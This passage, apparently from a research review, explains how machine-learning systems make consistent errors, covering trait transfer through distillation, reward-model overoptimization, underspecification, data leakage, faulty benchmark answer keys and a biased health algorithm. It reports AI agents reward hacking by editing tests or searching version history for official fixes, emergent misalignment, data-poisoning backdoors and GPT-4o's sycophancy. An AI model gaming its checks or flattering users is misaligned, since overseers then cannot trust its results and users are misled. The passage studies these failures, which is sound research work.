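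The researchers then used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code as the teacher. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The student also made 2% more false statements on TruthfulQA.

In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though checking every final answer in its training data would have found no mistakes.

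A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model computes w₁a + w₂b from an input (a, b), and the teacher and student both start with the weights (1, 1).

1. A developer trains the teacher to give a higher output on the input (0, 1), which moves its weights to (1, 2). The higher output is the trait.
2. The student never sees (0, 1). It trains only to copy the teacher on the unrelated input (3, 1), where the teacher's output is 5 and its own is 4.
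3. Training changes each weight in proportion to this gap and to the number that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights become (1.3, 1.1).
4. On (0, 1), the student's output has risen from 1 to 1.1, closer to the teacher's 2.

If the student had started with weights (3, 1), its output on the input (3, 1) would have been 10. Training it to match the teacher on that input would have changed its weights to (1.5, 0.5) and lowered its output on (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5, further from the teacher's.

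Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher, on any data, it cannot move in the opposite direction. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher was training to do.

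The experiments fit the theorem. Students reliably picked up an animal preference from teachers built on the same original model, but not from most others. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that they share a starting point. Putting the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them had no effect. The results held up when the researchers repeated the training five times, so a new training run on the same numbers would probably not remove the trait. Within a single student, though, the trait appeared in only some answers.

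### Filtering the data and tracing the cause

Filters work best on flaws that someone can recognise in a single example, such as a white wolf with the wrong label. Cloud and colleagues' filters failed because nothing in any one example was wrong. Souly and colleagues list filtering as a subject for future research and cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model chosen responses that never appeared in its training text.

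Cloud and colleagues recommend that developers also record where their data and models come from. The numbers in their experiments looked harmless, but a developer would have had reason to reject them after learning that a misaligned copy of the same model had generated them. Such records matter more as developers train new models on the outputs of older ones.

Once a flaw has reached a model, engineers can look for traces of it in the model's internal numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared these numbers before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately or strongly with the changes on the test questions, which links the unexpected answers to the fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues cite a similar result from Minder and colleagues (2026), who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces of its data in the differences between the numbers before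 and after.

These comparisons need a copy of the model from before the flaw was introduced, so they suit fine-tuning, where the original model usually still exists. They are less useful when a false claim was in the training text from the start, because there is no earlier version trained without it.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planting flaws in training data gives good evidence of what the flaws cause, because the flawed model and its control differ in little else. It also gives good evidence of how much flawed data it takes, because the researchers choose the amount. The results don't support a single safe limit. A model learns a mistaken label when it outnumbers the right one within a group, about 250 documents can create a simple backdoor however much clean text there is, and insecure code has to make up most of the examples before it affects the model's answers on other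 subjects.

The experiments reveal little about how often natural flaws cause errors. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, but the estimate doesn't measure how much anyone has altered. TechSpot notes that the web is full of false medical claims and that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains outdated treatments. A control model trained on ordinary web text has therefore also learned from some misinformation, so the experiments measure only the added effect of the planted text.

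Natural flaws may also affect models differently. Most studies of emergent misalignment use examples that come at least partly from another language model. Betley and colleagues report that when *Persona features control emergent misalignment* used wrong answers written by people, the model still became broadly misaligned, but its answers also tended to be incoherent.

*Too Consistent to Detect* suggested that misconceptions in training data cause some self-consistent errors. The experiments with planted flaws make this plausible but do not prove it for any particular error. Proving it would require removing the suspect text, retraining the model and checking whether its answer changed, which is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one.

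## Training experiments: how a wrongly specified objective shapes behaviour

A model can learn the wrong behaviour from accurate data if its training objective rewards that behaviour. The taxi model in the theory section learned to pad its estimates for this reason. Retraining with a new seed doesn't help, because the objective rewards the same behaviour in every copy. A developer who judges those copies by the training objective will see the same high score each time and may conclude that the model works.

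Objectives can go wrong in different ways. A proxy can track what people want at first, then stop tracking it after a model has trained heavily on the proxy. The scoring program can have loopholes, such as tests the model can edit. An objective can also leave some behaviour unspecified, so models that behave very differently in use get the same score.

### When a useful proxy stops being useful

People can't rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score then serves as the objective. This score is only a proxy for human judgement and can be flawed in odd ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

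A calculation adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how such a flaw can be harmless at first and serious later. Suppose a model can give three answers: a good one with a quality of 0.9, a mediocre one with 0.6, and a poor one with 0.4 that includes an apology. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 if there is an apology, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The smaller λ is, the more strongly training favours answers with a high reward.

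| Training pressure | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Poor answer with apology | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves quality because the better of the two common answers also gets a higher reward. Strong training raises the reward further but lowers quality, because it favours an apology, the one rare answer that the reward model scores too highly. After strong training, the model apologises in 86% of runs, and at temperature zero it would apologise in all of them.

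Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

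They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the proxy score as the reward. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the weights stay fixed, the model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers plotted both scores against the distance d from the starting model. This is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

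d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

As the distance grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If R is the gain in the gold score, the curves were close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of about 6 answers would gain 0.75 and the best of about 150 would gain 1, but the best of 22,000 would gain only 0.75 again. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

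Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats the right stopping point for training as dependent on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and his colleagues also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their tests it only stopped the model earlier on the same curve, though they warn that other settings might give a different result.

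They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Training then leads the model to write at lengths the comparisons never covered. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy as they go, but each extra round helps less. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd ln k to the gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

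Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Not every proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which always exceeds the true score by the same amount still ranks answers in the same order as the true score, so picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set cannot make the chosen answer systematically worse. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe conditions under which quality only improves, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

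*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning using a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. On another set of 320 questions, the trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a client who couldn't check the law might well have preferred them.

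### Scorers with loopholes

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and scores it by running a set of tests. The agent can repair the code, but it might instead edit the tests or copy the official fix from the project's history. If it edits the tests, they will pass on every rerun even though the bug is still there.

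*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when they can use software tools. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell between 0.6% and 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions of the task.

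A later test of frontier coding models was less reassuring. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave the models hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment designed to keep the answers out of reach. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. Some went further and tried to recover deleted material from version-control storage, or searched the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

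These two results can both be right, because one is the share of task attempts that involved cheating and the other is the share of models that tried to cheat at least once. A model that cheats on 1% of tasks has an 87% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. Task difficulty also matters, because a model has less to gain from a shortcut when it can solve the problem honestly. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, so its clean record there is weak evidence of what it would do on problems it could not solve.

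The count also depends on what qualifies as cheating. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counted an attempt only if the agent ran commands that showed its purpose, such as editing the program that collects the measurements. Attempts counted even if they were blocked or the agent later undid them. A model's stated reasoning could support a finding but was not required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. The auditors recorded false claims of success separately and left out 11 borderline cases. An audit with looser rules would report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

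*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing, recommends that researchers report how many independent runs they made, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. Closing the loophole changes the objective, so it can expose errors that reruns miss. If a high score disappears once the agent can no longer edit the tests, the score did not come from fixing the code.

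Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where a model learned it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment, described in the previous section, can result from hacks learned in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its own models. One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions a model sees during training. If a hack has already affected other behaviour, repairing the faulty scorer will not undo what the model has learned.

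### Objectives that leave behaviour open

Sometimes the objective contains no mistake but does not determine everything the developer cares about. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces this problem with a simple epidemic model. Each infected person infects β others a day and remains infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only that difference.

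Suppose the rate is 0.3 a day. The disease might last one day with β = 1.3, or ten days with β = 0.4. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. If a program adjusts β and D to fit the data, the pair it settles on depends on where it starts. With the same starting point it will return the same forecast every time, so repeating the run won't reveal that a very different forecast fits just as well.

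Large neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model, and the random seed can determine which of many equally good solutions training finds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the same pictures with different seeds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and distorted versions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, varying the seed only in the last stage of training.

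| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied about 20 times as much on some distorted ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones, so a developer could not have used the standard test to pick the copy that handled distortion best.

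Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary pictures on average, though both were right about 76% of the time. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings, they disagreed on 51%. A developer who retrained the network and checked only the overall score would call the result reproducible and miss these disagreements.

The researchers found similar differences in systems where errors matter more. They trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the seed in the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 copies of a language model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes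 about jobs. The correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

For the pneumonia detectors in the first section, recognising the hospital improved the score, so training would push every copy towards that shortcut. With an underspecified objective, by contrast, some copies take a shortcut and others don't, so retraining with new seeds can reveal the problem if someone compares the copies on inputs unlike the standard test. The experiments date from 2020 and don't directly cover today's language models. However, copies of BiT, one of the best image models of its time, also varied, which suggests that a larger model and more data do not necessarily remove the variation.

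### Scores that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence (hallucination). If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Of ten widely used tests that the researchers examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

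They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the question states openly. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that does not match its own formula and would make guessing worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds.)

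| Chance that the answer is right | Average score for guessing, no penalty | Average score for guessing, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score −201 points per 100 questions, against −56 for the newer model. This is only an illustration, because nobody had told either model about a penalty. The rule also has a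 weakness, since a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would score zero, higher than both.

Better data would not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts such one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable.

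Reruns reveal some of these guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw all three replies would know not to trust them. At temperature zero, the model would probably have repeated a single date, which would have looked like knowledge even though it was still a guess.

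Some researchers reject the idea that better scoring could solve the problem. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination follows inevitably from the transformer, the design behind current language models. It relies partly on a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can learn every computable function, so each will be wrong about something. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that hallucination is inevitable, though such a program would be much less useful than a language model. The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model learning when to abstain.

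*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that right-or-wrong marking favours guessing, and extends the point to reward models. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident and detailed answers, training will teach a language model to invent details.

A stated penalty can change a model's behaviour in the right direction without producing the exact rule that the formula describes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without any instruction, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given thresholds, it abstained more as they rose, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence. If the threshold rose by 20 points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 30 points for it to be as likely to answer as before.

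Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their proposed scoring, so their paper shows what an ideal test-taker should do, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from test scores. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning and varying its size. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that the objective affects how often models guess, at least on the mathematics problems tested. If the reward were too large, a model could do well by answering almost nothing.

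### Evidence about causes

These experiments differ in how well they isolate the objective as the cause. Gao and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed the size of the reward model or the amount of data used to train it, and the point of decline moved with these changes. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed between their 50 copies of ResNet-50, so the differences between them must come from the random choices in training.

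The evidence on where reward hacking comes from is weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was made by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the comparison suggestive, since it covers a single family of models and a single test. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the extra training caused the change. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets models' searches for answers as a shortcut they learned in training environments where the answer was available. This would explain why they kept looking after the researchers had removed it, but the study observed only finished models. A direct test would train one copy of a model in environments where answers are available and another in environments where they have been removed, then compare how often each searches for answers in an environment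 that contains none.

Experiments with artificial scorers also miss some of the errors that occur in practice. In the experiment by Gao and his colleagues, the gold score was correct by definition. In real training, people make the judgements, and they can prefer an answer that only looks right. The researchers mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Their curves measure how far a proxy departs from the judgements it imitates, so they exclude any further gap between those judgements and what people actually need. The standard can also be wrong in deployed systems. One health algorithm, for example, used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for it.

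The gold model and the proxies also share the same basic design, and Gao and his colleagues warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to real settings. If the models have the same flaws, an answer that exploits a flaw in a proxy may also score too highly on the gold model, and true quality would start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

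## Audits and case records: consistent errors in published results and deployed systems

Data leakage is a common reason published machine-learning results are reproducible but wrong, as in the brain-scan study from the first section. Information that a model would not have in real use gets into its training or test data, so the model scores better than it could in practice.

Suppose a developer trains a program to predict from a blood test which patients will recover. Half of them do, and the blood test in fact contains no information about recovery, so a sound test would find an accuracy of 50%. But some patients appear in the file more than once. After a random split into training and test data, 40% of the test records are copies of training records. If the program has memorised its training records, it gets every copy right and half of the other records right, and scores

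0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

Anyone who reruns the code will get 70% again. A new random split will give a similar figure, because the copies are still in the file. The score falls to 50% only when someone removes the copies.

### Leakage in 17 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers in which researchers looked for mistakes of this kind in their own fields. Together, these reviews found errors in 329 studies across 17 fields, and every review reported leakage. The peer-reviewed version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gives the total as 294 studies.

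They sort leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The researchers did not keep the training and test data apart. Duplicate records are one example. Another is choosing a model's inputs by checking which of them work best on all the data, including the test cases.
- The model uses an input that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
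- The test cases differ from the cases that the study makes claims about. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan also put the pneumonia detectors from the first section in this group.

A new seed would not have exposed the blood pressure drugs or the missing borderline cases, because both were part of the study's design. Someone needed medical knowledge to see that the drugs revealed the answer.

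The survey is weaker evidence of how common leakage is. Eleven of the reviews state how many studies they examined. By the preprint's count, they found problems in 297 of 487, or 61%. The proportion ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to 62 of 62 in radiology. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read only the published papers and could not see mistakes in the code. But people are more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem, which would push the 61% above the true rate for machine learning in science.

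Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct, so they count any data leakage as a failure of reproducibility, even if a rerun gives the same result.

### The civil-war forecasts

Their most detailed case comes from political science. Several papers in leading journals had reported that newer machine-learning methods, such as random forests, predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined every paper in their review that made this claim and found leakage in all of them.

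Most of the errors came from missing data. Records of poor or unstable countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with plausible values generated by a program. This is called imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) imputed the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) later wrongly reused an imputed dataset. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) included inputs that were proxies for civil war itself.

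Imputation can leak the answer into the data. Suppose a table lists each country's income and whether it had a civil war, and half the incomes are missing. If countries at war tend to be poor, an imputation program that uses the whole table will fill in low incomes for countries at war and high incomes for the others. A forecasting model can then "predict" war from the filled-in incomes, because they were based on whether there was a war. A real forecaster would not have that information, since the war would not have happened yet.

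After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the newer methods did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They note that reading the papers alone would not have revealed any of these errors. Shared materials allowed them to find the errors, but sharing had also helped spread the problem, since two of the papers reused imputed data. Readers might have mistaken several papers with results favouring the newer methods for independent confirmation.

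### Why rerunning comes late

Leek and Peng, two biostatisticians at Johns Hopkins University, had warned about this gap some years earlier. Their paper *Reproducible research can still be wrong* (2015) argues that science should prevent bad analyses instead of relying on reviewers to catch them, because datasets are growing more complex and journals receive more papers than statisticians can check. In *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?* (2015), Peng doubts that reproducibility will do much to restore confidence in science, because other people can recompute a result only at the end of the research process, after the poor work has been done. The blog post *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013) adds that readers mostly want to know whether an analysis was appropriate, which requiring reproducibility does not address.

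Shared code and data still help other people find mistakes, as they did with the brain-scan study. Peng (2015) discusses an influential study that linked high government debt to slow economic growth. A spreadsheet mistake had left out several countries, and an unusual way of weighting the data had produced an apparent debt threshold beyond which growth suffered. Herndon and colleagues found both problems because they could redo the calculation. When they used a standard weighting, they found a smoother pattern instead of a threshold.

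Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to help prevent leakage by filling in a "model info sheet" with every study, giving precise reasons why each type of leakage is absent. They argue that such sheets would have exposed the errors in all the civil-war papers. How well the sheets work depends on the researcher knowing what to look for, particularly when judging whether an input is legitimate. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of research on cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem in that field and recommends the same sheets.

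### Faulty answer keys

The civil-war papers had correct records of which countries went to war, but several tests of AI models have had faulty answer keys that distorted the scores.

Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test from the repeated-run studies. The errors included wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 sound tasks in their study of agents and also compared results on the full and corrected sets. On the corrected set, accuracy was significantly higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better, but consistency did not reliably improve.

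Suppose an agent does all 50 tasks correctly on every run and always reports 95% confidence, but is marked wrong on 24 of them because of errors in the answer key. Its measured accuracy is 52%, which makes it look badly overconfident. Scored only on the 26 sound tasks, its accuracy is 100%. Its outcome consistency is perfect in both cases, because consistent failure scores as highly as consistent success.

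SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to repair the software, and a program marks the repair by running tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

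In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests require details that the description does not. In one, the model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests look for a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for work that nobody requested. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs. Another seven problems have various other faults.

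A model that fixed the described bug perfectly could fail such a test in all 64 runs. Repeated runs still helped the auditors decide which problems to examine. When a capable model keeps failing the same problem, either the model or the test is at fault, but the engineers had to review the problems to determine which.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Those might have the opposite fault, tests so lax that a wrong repair passes every time. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, so agreement among human reviewers did not guarantee sound tests either.

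The audit also found that some scores were too high because the projects are public and some of the official repairs were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems, and each could reproduce details of specific repairs. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. A model can repeat a memorised repair on every run, so its consistency is little evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

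### The replacement test

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

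| Test | Tasks in the test | Tasks reviewed closely | Tasks judged faulty | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents with a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | At least 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | At least 34% |

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are too hard and others too easy. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, on the online forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This may not conflict with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken, because that estimate includes tasks with lax tests, which are easy to pass. Without the tasks whose main fault was lax tests,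 OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so one that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests or copying could explain those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from a project's history.

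The main conclusion is fairly secure, even though OpenAI sells coding models and benefits when people blame a model's failure on the test. OpenAI's audits also found evidence that its own models had memorised answers, and the separate audit reached a broadly similar figure for unsolvable tasks.

### From tests to systems in use

The benchmark auditors knew how many tasks each test contained, but nobody has a list of all the systems in use, and an error in one of them enters the record only after somebody exposes it. Errors that repeat on every run may be especially likely to go unrecorded, because people may take them for normal behaviour. If consistent and intermittent errors were equally common, but users noticed half of the intermittent ones and only a tenth of the consistent ones, the record would contain five intermittent errors for each consistent one. Case records are therefore evidence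 that consistent errors happen in practice and of how people found them, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Some chose the patients with a commercial algorithm that used a year of insurance records to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The reasoning was that the sickest patients usually cost the most.

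Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors to be considered for it.

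The algorithm did well at its objective, which was to predict costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed any unfairness. The algorithm also didn't use race as an input.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Among patients at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help. The cause was a gap in spending. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital treated the prediction as a sign that Black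 patients needed less help.

The predictions were wrong only as a guide to who was sick. They were right for an insurer planning next year's budget because the spending gap was real, so neither more runs nor better cost predictions would have revealed the error.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested whether the choice of objective was responsible. They trained new models on the same kind of records and changed only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The company that made the algorithm then confirmed, in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, that Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess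 by 84%.

This evidence is unusually strong for a deployed system. Outsiders rarely get an algorithm's scores, its objective and an independent measure of health. The researchers had all three, so they could identify both the error and its cause.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

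The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

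OpenAI had checked the model before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks specifically tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluation scores and the user trial, a decision it later called wrong.

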